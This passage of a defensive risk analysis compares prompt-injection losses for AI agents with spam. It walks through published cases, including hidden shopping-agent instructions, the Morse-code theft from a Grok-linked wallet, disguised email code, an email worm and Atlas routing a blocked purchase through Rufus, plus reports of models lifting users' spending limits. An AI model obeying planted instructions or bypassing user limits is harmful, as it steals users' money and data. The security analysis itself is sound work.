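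Provenance marks, which record where a piece of content came from, face the same difficulty. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, and attaches a tamper-evident record to images, documents and other files. Its conformance programme lets makers of creative tools, publishers and verification services test whether their systems work together. Laws in the European Union and California that require machine-readable labels on AI-generated content should encourage its use. But *AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can show where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. Similarly, a signed document may be authentic and still contain an injection, and a forum comment will usually have no mark.

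Tracking sources inside the agent may be more useful. Browser tools often merge an article, its adverts and its readers' comments into one run of text, so the model has to guess who wrote what. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 real injections in four page formats. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, and 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved its structure. Few models failed to process either format, so the difference probably comes from the extra information about where the text sat on the page.

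*PIPES* (2026) proposes checking each tool's response before the model reads it. Some tools return information in fixed fields, and a developer can mark each field in advance with its source. In a restaurant app, for example, the platform supplies the address and customers write the reviews, so a review claiming that the restaurant has moved could not override the platform's address. This works best when fields are narrow and stable, and an ordinary web page doesn't have such fields.

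*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) goes further and proposes labelling everything the agent reads with the channel, the person or account, and the device it came from. The label stays when the model rewrites the text, so a saved summary of an attacker's note keeps the note's label. The labels don't show whether a given stranger is honest, so software outside the model uses them to limit what a stranger's text can make the agent do.

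## What does one missed attack cost, compared with one missed spam message?

A missed spam message wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. A missed attack on an agent may cost nothing, if the attacker was only playing a prank, or it may cost tens of thousands of dollars. But attacks on agents are much rarer than spam, so a fair comparison has to include the number of misses as well as the cost of each one.

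### Expected loss

The expected loss is the average loss if the same situation happened many times over:

expected loss = items read × base rate × miss rate × loss per miss

The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious, and the miss rate is the share of malicious items that get past the defence. An agent's defence includes the model's own resistance, so in this calculation an attack counts as a miss only if it works.

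Suppose a person receives a million emails, and an agent reads a million emails, web pages and documents.

| | Spam in an inbox | Attacks on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious items | 500,000 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected misses | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Loss per miss | $0.025 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $125 | $5,000 |

These figures are illustrative, though some have a basis. About half of all email is spam, and five seconds of time is worth 2.5 cents at $18 an hour. Ten attacks per million items is roughly the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found injections on the web. The $50,000 figure has the least support because so few losses are on record.

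The agent suffers 50,000 times fewer misses, but each one costs two million times as much, so the expected loss is 40 times higher.

The losses are also spread very differently. The email user loses the $125 in 5,000 small amounts and notices each one. About 90% of agents would process their million items without any loss, and the rest would lose $50,000 or more. At 100 items a day, a million items takes 27 years. Most users would therefore have an agent that had never been fooled, and might reasonably give it more access.

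### What spam costs

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $65 per person. They considered this conservative, since other writers often put the cost at $50 billion. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a post by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, explains that the estimate includes both spending on technology and the cost to users. Rao and Reiley calculated the cost to users by multiplying the number of messages that got past filters by the cost of dealing with each one.

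Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, and they cost other people about $100 for every dollar they earned. An attacker who gets an agent to send $1,000 receives most of it, so the same amount of harm earns the attacker far more than it earns a spammer.

The 2.5 cents doesn't include losses from the occasional missed email that defrauds its reader. Suppose one in 100 of the 5,000 missed messages is a phishing email, and one in 1,000 of those costs its reader $1,100, the average loss in the FBI's phishing complaints. That adds $55 to the $125. Business email compromise would add more, but it makes up a small part of the mail that filters miss.

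### When the answer flips

If the other figures stay fixed, each extra dollar of loss per missed attack adds ten cents to the agent's expected loss. At that rate, attacks cost more than spam only if the average successful attack costs more than $1,250.

| Loss per successful attack | Example | Expected loss per million items |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | The fake licence key on a site that Zscaler found | $0.30 |
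| $100 | A gift card added to a shopping agent's order | $10 |
| $1,250 | Break-even with spam | $125 |
| $50,000 | The illustrative case above | $5,000 |
| $123,000 | The average complaint of business email compromise | $12,300 |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hypothetical attack on shopping agents. A website that lists discounts contains hidden text telling the agents to add a $100 gift card to the order, send it to the attacker and keep it off the user's screen. If the checkout shows only a total price, the user may approve the order.

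A user could try to keep losses in the cheaper rows by setting a spending limit, but this helps only if the agent can't change the limit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed users' policies and lifted their spending limits.

The answer can also reverse if attacks are rare enough. Nakibly and Babo found one attack in about 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, with a loss of $50,000 and a miss rate of 1%, the expected loss per million items is about $150, close to the figure for spam. On the wider web, only about one address in 100 million contained an attempt to extract secrets or hidden instructions, which would reduce the expected loss to about $5. Based on the attacks researchers have counted so far, one could reasonably conclude that injections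 against agents cause smaller losses than spam does to people.

But the miss rate may be much higher than 1%. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 63 email agents that people can actually use. The attacker needs to know only the victim's email address, and sends an email that imitates a technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox has run out of storage, and presents the harmful action as the fix. In controlled trials, this worked in 353 of 480 attempts, or 74%, while standard injection templates worked in 5% to 8%. The attack hijacked all 63 agents, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. If all ten attacks in the agent's million items were this effective, about seven would succeed, and the expected loss would be about $370,000.

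The cost of spam can't vary nearly as much. If every one of the million emails were spam and the filter missed 1%, the lost attention would cost $250. With no filter, the original 500,000 spam messages would cost $12,500.

### What attacks have cost so far

Most of the famous prompt injection cases are demonstrations by researchers. Hackread calls EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a data breach "in production", but describes only the researchers' work and mentions no customer who lost data. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which measures how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone carried one out.

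In 2026 the security company Capsule disclosed ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents. Microsoft patched it, but Capsule's research indicated that an attacker could still steer an agent towards exposing data through Outlook actions it was permitted to take. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, states that this flaw and one in Salesforce's Agentforce "were exploited in practice". Hackread's account of the Copilot flaw describes only Capsule's research, so that phrase may refer to the researchers' own tests.

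TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test by the security team Salt Labs of Manus, a general-purpose agent that they had connected to Gmail. They first sent an email with hidden instructions, which Manus recognised as malicious and reported to the user. They then tried several disguises, and the one that worked was JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with very few distinct characters. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the email and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and Salt Labs has confirmed that the attack no longer works.

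A late warning about an agent is worth much less than a late report of spam, because the agent may already have acted.

Demonstrations like these are common. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways over ten days in July 2026.

Real losses are harder to find. One of the largest on record is the theft from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The wallet belonged to a service called Bankr, whose bot carries out transactions when users ask for them in posts. It had created a wallet for Grok's account automatically. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* give the main steps:

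1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which gave the wallet access to Bankr's transfer tools.
2. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankr's bot.
3. The translated message was an instruction to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens to a particular wallet.
4. The bot made the transfer, and the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards.

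OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to Bankr's founder, about 80% of the funds came back and the rest is in dispute, so the lasting loss may be $30,000 to $40,000. This is in the same range as the illustrative $50,000, though one case can't establish an average. The wallet was unusually easy to rob because anyone could write to Grok, and Grok's posts controlled the money.

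*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post by the makers of a tool that scans prompts for weaknesses, lists at least six incidents over about 18 months in which attackers drained funds from cryptocurrency agents. The makers have a product to promote, and they acknowledge that their sources disagree about some details. Cryptocurrency may also be over-represented because blockchain transfers are public, so outsiders can see thefts that a bank or an employer might keep quiet.

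By August 2026, there were few publicly documented large losses from prompt injection outside cryptocurrency. CraftedSignal (2026), a security news feed, stated that, as of May, nobody had reported a high-profile catastrophe at the scale of a large enterprise. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The fake sites that Zscaler found and the file that Forever Security reported in October were real attacks, but neither company reported any losses to victims.

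The small number of known losses supports the optimists, but the record is bound to be incomplete. Victims of data theft may not know about it, companies seldom disclose it voluntarily, and investigators who find stolen data may never trace the theft to a prompt injection in an email.

### Why a spam message needs a person

An email advert for pills can't do anything by itself. The recipient has to open it, believe it, follow the link, enter card details and confirm the order. They can stop at any step, and nearly everyone who received one of Storm's pharmacy adverts ignored it.

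An agent can read a message and act on it within seconds, without anyone checking the message or the action. People use agents so they don't have to handle each message themselves.

Some injections still have to fool a person to do harm. The security company Blue41 tested a European bank's AI assistant by putting instructions in the description of a bank transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be led to display a phishing message. The customer would still have had to fall for it, so the loss would be closer to that of an ordinary phishing email. But the message would be very convincing, because it would appear inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. Blue41 notes that an assistant with more powers would allow other kinds of attack.

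Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives a simple test of whether an agent can leak its user's data. The danger comes from combining three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data out

EchoLeak had all three. The attacker's email was the untrusted content, the rest of the inbox was the private data, and an image that loaded automatically was the way to send that data out. Software loads an image by requesting it from a web address, so if the attacker gets the assistant to put stolen text into that address, the attacker's server receives the text with the request.

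Willison listed more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak. But he warned that vendors can't protect users who connect tools from different makers, because each tool may be safe until somebody combines it with another. Sometimes a single tool creates the risk, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read bug reports from strangers, read private code and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

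Willison's test is for data theft, and some other attacks can succeed without meeting all of its conditions. The thief who emptied Grok's wallet didn't need private data, and an attacker who only wants to delete files doesn't need a way to send data out.

### A few attacks could cause most of the harm

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large ones account for most of the total. Suppose 100 injections succeed. Ninety cost $10 each, nine cost $1,000 each, and one costs $5 million because it reaches a company's payment system. The average is about $50,000, but without the largest loss it is $100.

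Someone who saw only 50 of those 100 attacks would have an even chance of missing the $5 million one. If they missed it, they would estimate the average loss at around $100 and conclude that attacks on agents cost much less than spam. So if losses are heavy-tailed, a short record of mostly small losses is weak evidence that the average is small.

Nobody has enough data to show that losses from agents follow this pattern, but there are reasons to expect it.

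Most online accounts let people reset a password by email, so whoever controls a mailbox can often take over the accounts connected to it. Wu and colleagues call email the "root of trust for digital identity". In Willison's example, an attacker emails an assistant instructions to forward its user's password reset messages and then delete them. The loss depends on what the victim's other accounts contain, which could be almost nothing or a company's payroll. According to a 2026 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

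A missed spam message is gone once the user deletes it. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* explains how an injection can stay in an agent's long-term memory or in a user's old email, so that the agent reads it again in later sessions. Suppose an agent ignores a planted email 95% of the time but summarises the same folder every day. If the readings were independent, the chance that it obeys the email at least once in 30 days would be about 79%. The readings would not be fully independent, but a stored injection still has more chances to work than one the agent reads once.

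One successful attack can spread to other agents. The same essay describes an experimental "AI worm", in which an email told an assistant to copy the email's instructions, along with private data, into the replies it drafted. When the user sent a reply, the recipient's assistant could pick up the instructions and do the same. If each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.5 others, one initial success produces an average of two hijacked agents in total, including the first. At 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or more, the attack keeps growing until somebody stops it or it runs out of agents. In the experiment, the spread was sublinear, meaning that it slowed as it went on.

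Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a more recent example, which the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. Researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign them up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page contained instructions to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact, inviting them to sign up too, and the agent followed them. The attack could spread further only if those contacts gave the same task to a vulnerable agent, which should slow it down considerably.

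Zenity also found that an agent can gain the powers of other agents. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which completed the order. Grok's wallet was similarly vulnerable because Grok could pass instructions to a bot that could move money.

Researchers have demonstrated all of these mechanisms, but nobody has publicly reported criminals combining them in a large attack. According to the essay on the kill chain, its two main examples lack some stages of a full attack, such as the attacker sending new commands to a hijacked agent.

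### When should a filter block something?

A filter can raise a false alarm or miss a malicious item, and the right setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss, and p the probability that an item is malicious, given everything the filter can detect about it.

If the filter lets the item through, the expected cost is p × M. If it blocks the item, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because blocking does harm only when the item was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when:

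p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

block when p > F ÷ (F + M)

| | F | M | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | $10 | $0.01 | 99.9% |
| Agent with access to valuable accounts | $1 | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| Agent that can lose at most $100 | $1 | $100 | about 1% |

M is one cent for spam because people can delete most adverts at a glance. Raising it to 2.5 cents would lower the threshold only to 99.75%. For the agent, M is the average cost of letting an attack past the filter, and some attacks that get past it may still fail. M would be $10,000 if a successful attack caused a $50,000 loss and one in five of those that reached the model succeeded.

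A spam filter that is 95% sure a message is spam should therefore still deliver it, while a filter protecting a powerful agent should block a document even if it is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

A false alarm in email can do more harm than it seems to. An essay in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, complained that people had begun to say "My spam filter ate your e-mail" almost every week. It also pointed out that a better filter can make each mistake worse, because people who often find real messages in the spam folder check it regularly, while those who find one only once a month hardly ever look.

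Graham's 90% threshold would be right if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss. The true ratio is probably much higher, though his filter also had other protection against false alarms.

The agent's threshold is so low that very weak evidence would justify blocking. If ten items in a million are attacks, the average item has a 0.001% chance of being one, and the threshold is ten times higher. A single word that is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless text would be enough to block a document. If M were above about $100,000, the filter should block even a document with no suspicious content, because the average risk would already exceed the threshold. At that point the sensible choice is to keep outside text away from the agent or reduce the possible loss.

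### A thousand false alarms for every attack

Blocking so readily also stops many harmless items. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. In a million items that include ten attacks, it would catch about 9.9 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 1,000 for each attack it caught.

If half of a million emails were spam, the same filter would catch 495,000 spam messages and wrongly flag 5,000 legitimate ones, which is one false alarm for every 99 catches. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate.

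The agent's filter could still be worth using. At $1 each, its false alarms would cost $10,000, and the attacks it caught would have cost $99,000. But if each false alarm held up a piece of work and cost $10, they would cost about $100,000 and the filter would no longer pay for itself. At the rate of attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, there would be over 30,000 false alarms for each attack caught, and the filter would lose money even if each false alarm cost only $1.

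Existing defences are not obviously better than this. The language model that judged emails in Microsoft's public contest flagged 5% of real office emails, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms for each attack caught. The text classifier flagged none of 1,000 emails, but that test is too small to show that false alarms are rare enough. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless emails would have about a 5% chance of passing it, and would raise 3,000 false alarms in a million items.

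To raise only one false alarm per attack, a filter would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would require testing the filter on about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm. Those items would also need to resemble what the agent reads in practice, including the many ordinary emails that ask someone to send or forward something.

Sending the flagged items to a person instead of blocking them would make each false alarm less disruptive. At a minute each, 10,000 items would take 167 hours to check, and the reviewer would see about 1,000 harmless ones between attacks. Most people would probably start approving everything long before that, just as developers click "Trust" whenever a coding tool asks about a folder.

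## How low have attack success rates fallen, and is that low enough?

Because filters raise so many false alarms, security depends heavily on how often the model obeys the injections it reads. That rate has fallen a long way, and the best models now resist nearly every attack in the published tests. This is probably good enough for an agent that can lose only a small sum. But the tests are too small to show that the rate is low enough for an agent that controls somebody's mailbox or a company's payments, and few let attackers adapt to the model being tested.

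### The optimists' best evidence

Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the test reports that developers publish when they release a model. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than its rivals in a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for competing models such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were as high as 92%.

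The Decoder's figures may overstate the danger from planted text because they may include attacks by the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Gray Swan ran one version of the test with planted text only and another that added jailbreaks and other attacks by the user. Success rates were higher in the second version, and The Decoder doesn't specify which one its figures come from.

The clearest improvement since then is in web browsing. Professional attackers worked with Anthropic to find injections that succeeded in 129 simulated browsing tasks. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, and that at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the tasks. With Anthropic's product safeguards switched on, those figures fell to 0.5% and 3.9%.

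In July, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with its strongest safeguards, called auto mode, turned on. Auto mode combines detectors that look for injected instructions in incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, spread across 11 of the scenarios.

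Opus 5 also came first in a newer Gray Swan test, built with several AI developers and British and American government institutes. The test extends a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). It has 28 scenarios in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as stealing data or moving money, and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

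| Claude model | Gray Swan test: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Browser test: attempts that succeed, no safeguards | Browser test: attempts that succeed, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0% |

OpenAI's models have improved too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a Gray Swan test with a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

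OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task in which they could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim, but notes that the attack success rate is zero only with auto mode on.

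### Why the figures don't form one trend

The rates of 63.0% in November 2025 and 2.0% in July 2026 don't establish a thirtyfold improvement, because the first allows 100 attempts and the second 15, and the scenarios and attacks are different. The choice of attacks also affects the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts, for example, was 20.0% on one Gray Swan set and 27.0% on the other.

Even in the table above, the two tests rank the models' safety differently. Sonnet 5 has the best browser result without safeguards and the worst Gray Swan result. Mythos 5 is close to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test but was hijacked eight times as often in the browser. Each model seems to have particular strengths and weaknesses that a single rate can't describe.

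Developers also keep making the tests harder, so published success rates can rise even when a model hasn't got worse. By spring 2026, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could no longer find a working attack on Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version on older models. Given 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios and against Opus 5 in 13, although only 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 worked. Switching on Anthropic's detectors reduced the 13 scenarios to four.

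Attack success rates also depend on the kind of task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Nearly all of these numbers were published by the companies whose products they describe. Gray Swan supplies many of the attacks, but it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and sells testing tools.

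| Result | Who wrote the attacks? | Who published it? | Did the attackers aim at the model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan test of Opus 5 | Contestants | Anthropic | No, the contest took place months before its release |
| Gray Swan test of Astra | Contestants | OpenAI | No, for the same reason |
| Browser test of Opus 5 | Professional attackers | Anthropic | Apparently not, they aimed at Opus 4.7 |
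| Coding test of Opus 5 | Gray Swan's automated attacker | Anthropic | Partly, since it trained on older models |

Anthropic said in May that the attackers had developed their injections against Opus 4.7. The browser entry assumes that the July card covers the same attacks, which is probably true because the card gives the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

OpenAI's internal test has a related weakness. OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test its models, so the test may miss any trick that GPT-Red doesn't find. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also cautions that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

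In May 2026, before OpenAI added its newer tests, VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed and found no two measures alike. Google had published no rate for Gemini 3, Meta had tested its separate protective software, not a model, and OpenAI had reported one score against attacks it already knew. Anthropic looked worst largely because it had tested more and published the results. A buyer who chose the lowest number would therefore favor companies that ran easy tests.

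### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt on an agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

This arithmetic is behind Willison's objection that blocking 99% of attacks isn't enough. The Gray Swan results include both single and repeated attempts, so they can be used to test the assumption that attempts are independent.

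| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | over 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

In every case, the measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent. Rounding doesn't explain the gap even for Opus 5, because a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would still predict 2.2%. So attempts are correlated, and an agent that resists one attack in a scenario will probably resist the next one there too.

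A simple model fits the Opus 4.5 results well. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten, and 63% after a hundred. Other percentages would fit too, and attacks might succeed in some of the scenarios the model treats as safe after a thousand attempts. But the curve seems to flatten because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts succeed mostly in the easy ones.

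In the browser test without safeguards, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and 3.7% of the attempts worked, or about 48. All of these successes came from just 11 scenarios, where attempts worked more than 40% of the time on average. The overall 3.7% rate therefore understates the risk to users in situations that are easy to attack and overstates it for users in the others.

A low average rate can therefore hide an attack that works nearly half the time. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour attackers, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. That argument is good for an attack on one company's private agent, but weaker for a popular product, which an attacker can practise on in private.

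### What zero out of 129 rules out

Zero successes don't imply a zero risk. If the true chance of breaking a scenario were 2.3%, all 129 would still hold about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios rules out a success rate above roughly 2.3% per scenario at 95% confidence. When no trial succeeds, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Using the 1,290 attempts made across those scenarios would give a limit of about 0.2% per attempt, but attempts within a scenario are too closely related to count as separate trials.

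Even the 2.3% limit applies only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what agents meet in real use, and they aren't. The test is probably harder than real use in one respect, because Anthropic chose strong attacks and made sure the agent always saw them, while most injections on the open web are crude. But the attacks were apparently designed for an older model without auto mode, and an attacker who targeted Opus 5 with auto mode might find weaknesses that these attackers had no reason to look for.

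Anthropic had previously run a week-long prize contest in which people directly attacked Opus 4.8 and several other models, with the models' names hidden. It was still setting up an equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. Such a contest would test the zero result better than another hundred scenarios with old attacks.

### Attackers who adapt and keep trying

Defences that looked strong have later failed against attackers who tried harder. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites the paper in its system cards when it warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". Anthropic's Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 come from such a set, though its coding results involve a more adaptive attacker.

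*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) measured how long different defences could stop a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from leaking secrets. After 250 attacks on each defence, none of the defended versions had given up all its secrets, and some had leaked only fragments of their instructions. When the attacks continued, every defence that relied on a model to recognise or resist them failed badly, the weakest after 39 rounds of ten attacks and the strongest after 277 rounds. The chatbot would leak little or nothing for hundreds of attacks, then reveal almost everything in a single round.

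The only protection that lasted was ordinary software that checked each reply for the secret text before the user saw it. With this check in place, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

This is weaker evidence about agents than it sounds. The attackers were users typing directly into the chatbot, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's safety filters. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also much older than Opus 5 or Astra. Still, a short test of an agent can probably also badly underestimate what a persistent attacker will achieve, because 250 failed attempts are a poor guide to the next 2,500.

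Developers disagree about whether humans or automated systems are better at finding attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the automated attacker GPT-Red had found working attacks in far more scenarios than human contestants had. They were describing different systems, so both may be right. Even so, a defence tested against only one kind of attacker has not been fully tested.

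### Six thousand emails

The optimists' best evidence from outside the labs is the Hacker News challenge, in which about 6,000 emails failed to make an agent running on Opus 4.6 leak a secret. If those emails were independent attempts, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.05%.

That is impressive, particularly as Opus 4.6 is an older model that did badly when it operated a graphical interface. The emails came from the public and were not selected for a benchmark. The challenge shows that a large crowd of casual attackers, given one well-defined secret to steal, can fail completely. Most people who would try to hijack an ordinary user's assistant are probably no more determined than these attackers.

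The challenge shows much less about determined attackers. In the first three days, senders averaged two and a half emails each, whereas the successful teams in Microsoft's contest typically failed dozens or hundreds of times before they beat a defence. Some senders surely tried more often than average, but few can have tried that often. Because almost every message in the inbox was an attack, the model may also have been more suspicious than it would be with ordinary email. And the challenge tested only whether the agent would reveal a secret, so the agent might still have agreed to forward a document or change an appointment.

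### Low enough for what?

Whether a rate is acceptable depends on how many attacks the agent will meet and how much each success costs. Rearranging the formula for expected loss gives:

highest acceptable success rate = acceptable loss per year ÷ (attacks per year × loss per success)

If ten in a million items are attacks, an agent that reads 100 items a day meets about one attack every three years. An agent that handles a company's public enquiries might meet a thousand a year. These figures and the others below are illustrative. The final column gives the number of independent scenarios, all without a successful attack, needed to demonstrate the rate under the rule of three.

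| Use | Attacks per year | Loss per success | Acceptable loss per year | Highest acceptable rate | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal shopping, $100 limit | 1/3 | $100 | $10 | 30% | 10 |
| Personal mailbox and accounts | 1/3 | $50,000 | $10 | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| Company enquiries, customer records | 1,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Company enquiries, payment system | 1,000 | $5 million | $10,000 | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

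Current models easily pass the shopping test. A fairly vulnerable model would be acceptable there, as long as the agent can't lift its own spending limit.

The mailbox is a closer call. Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan test is about three times the acceptable 0.06%, but that test uses strong attacks and leaves out the safeguards in Anthropic's products. With those safeguards, Opus 5 may well do better than 0.06% against the crude injections that researchers mostly find in the wild. So a careful user could reasonably accept the risk, but they would be guessing about attackers, because a test of 129 scenarios is far too small to confirm a rate that low. If strangers started targeting the user, there would be more attacks per year, so the acceptable rate would fall.

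If a million people each accept an expected loss of $10 a year on those terms, about 200 of them will lose $50,000 each year. The vendor can therefore expect several victims a week, even though any one user is unlikely to be among them. A single effective injection on a popular page could also produce 200 victims in an afternoon.

For the company agents, nobody has published evidence close to what the table requires. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a 1% success rate still represents "meaningful risk" for a browser agent, and 1% is 50 times the acceptable rate in the third row and 5,000 times the rate in the last. The company also needs to check which figure applies to its own agent, because the near-zero browser results are for Anthropic's products with their safeguards on. As VentureBeat pointed out about Opus 4.8, a developer who builds an agent directly on the model doesn't get those safeguards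 and should plan around the higher figure.

Lowering the attack success rate further can make a model more likely to mistake harmless text for an attack. In coding tasks, Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but Anthropic released it, arguing that it struck a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding such false alarms.

Reducing the loss from each successful attack can also make the risk acceptable. Under the formula, cutting that loss from $50,000 to $100 raises the acceptable attack success rate for a personal agent from 0.06% to 30%. A spending limit is much easier to check than a claim about how a model will respond to text that nobody has written yet.

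## Can limits on what an agent may do make a miss cheap?

Limits can keep the harm from a missed injection small when the worst outcome is a small payment, a bad draft or a deleted file that has a backup. They help much less with leaks, because nobody can take back a document that a stranger has read.

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker, and a few will make threats. The employer teaches the worker the rules but assumes some lies will succeed, so its software caps the refund each customer can get and flags emails that look like phishing. OpenAI advises developers to ask which controls a person in the agent's position would have, and to build them.

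Refunds are an easy case, though, because the only harm is lost money and the company knows in advance the most a deceived worker can give away. A tax return has no equivalent of a refund limit, because the agent either sends it to the wrong person or doesn't.

### Checking actions instead of text

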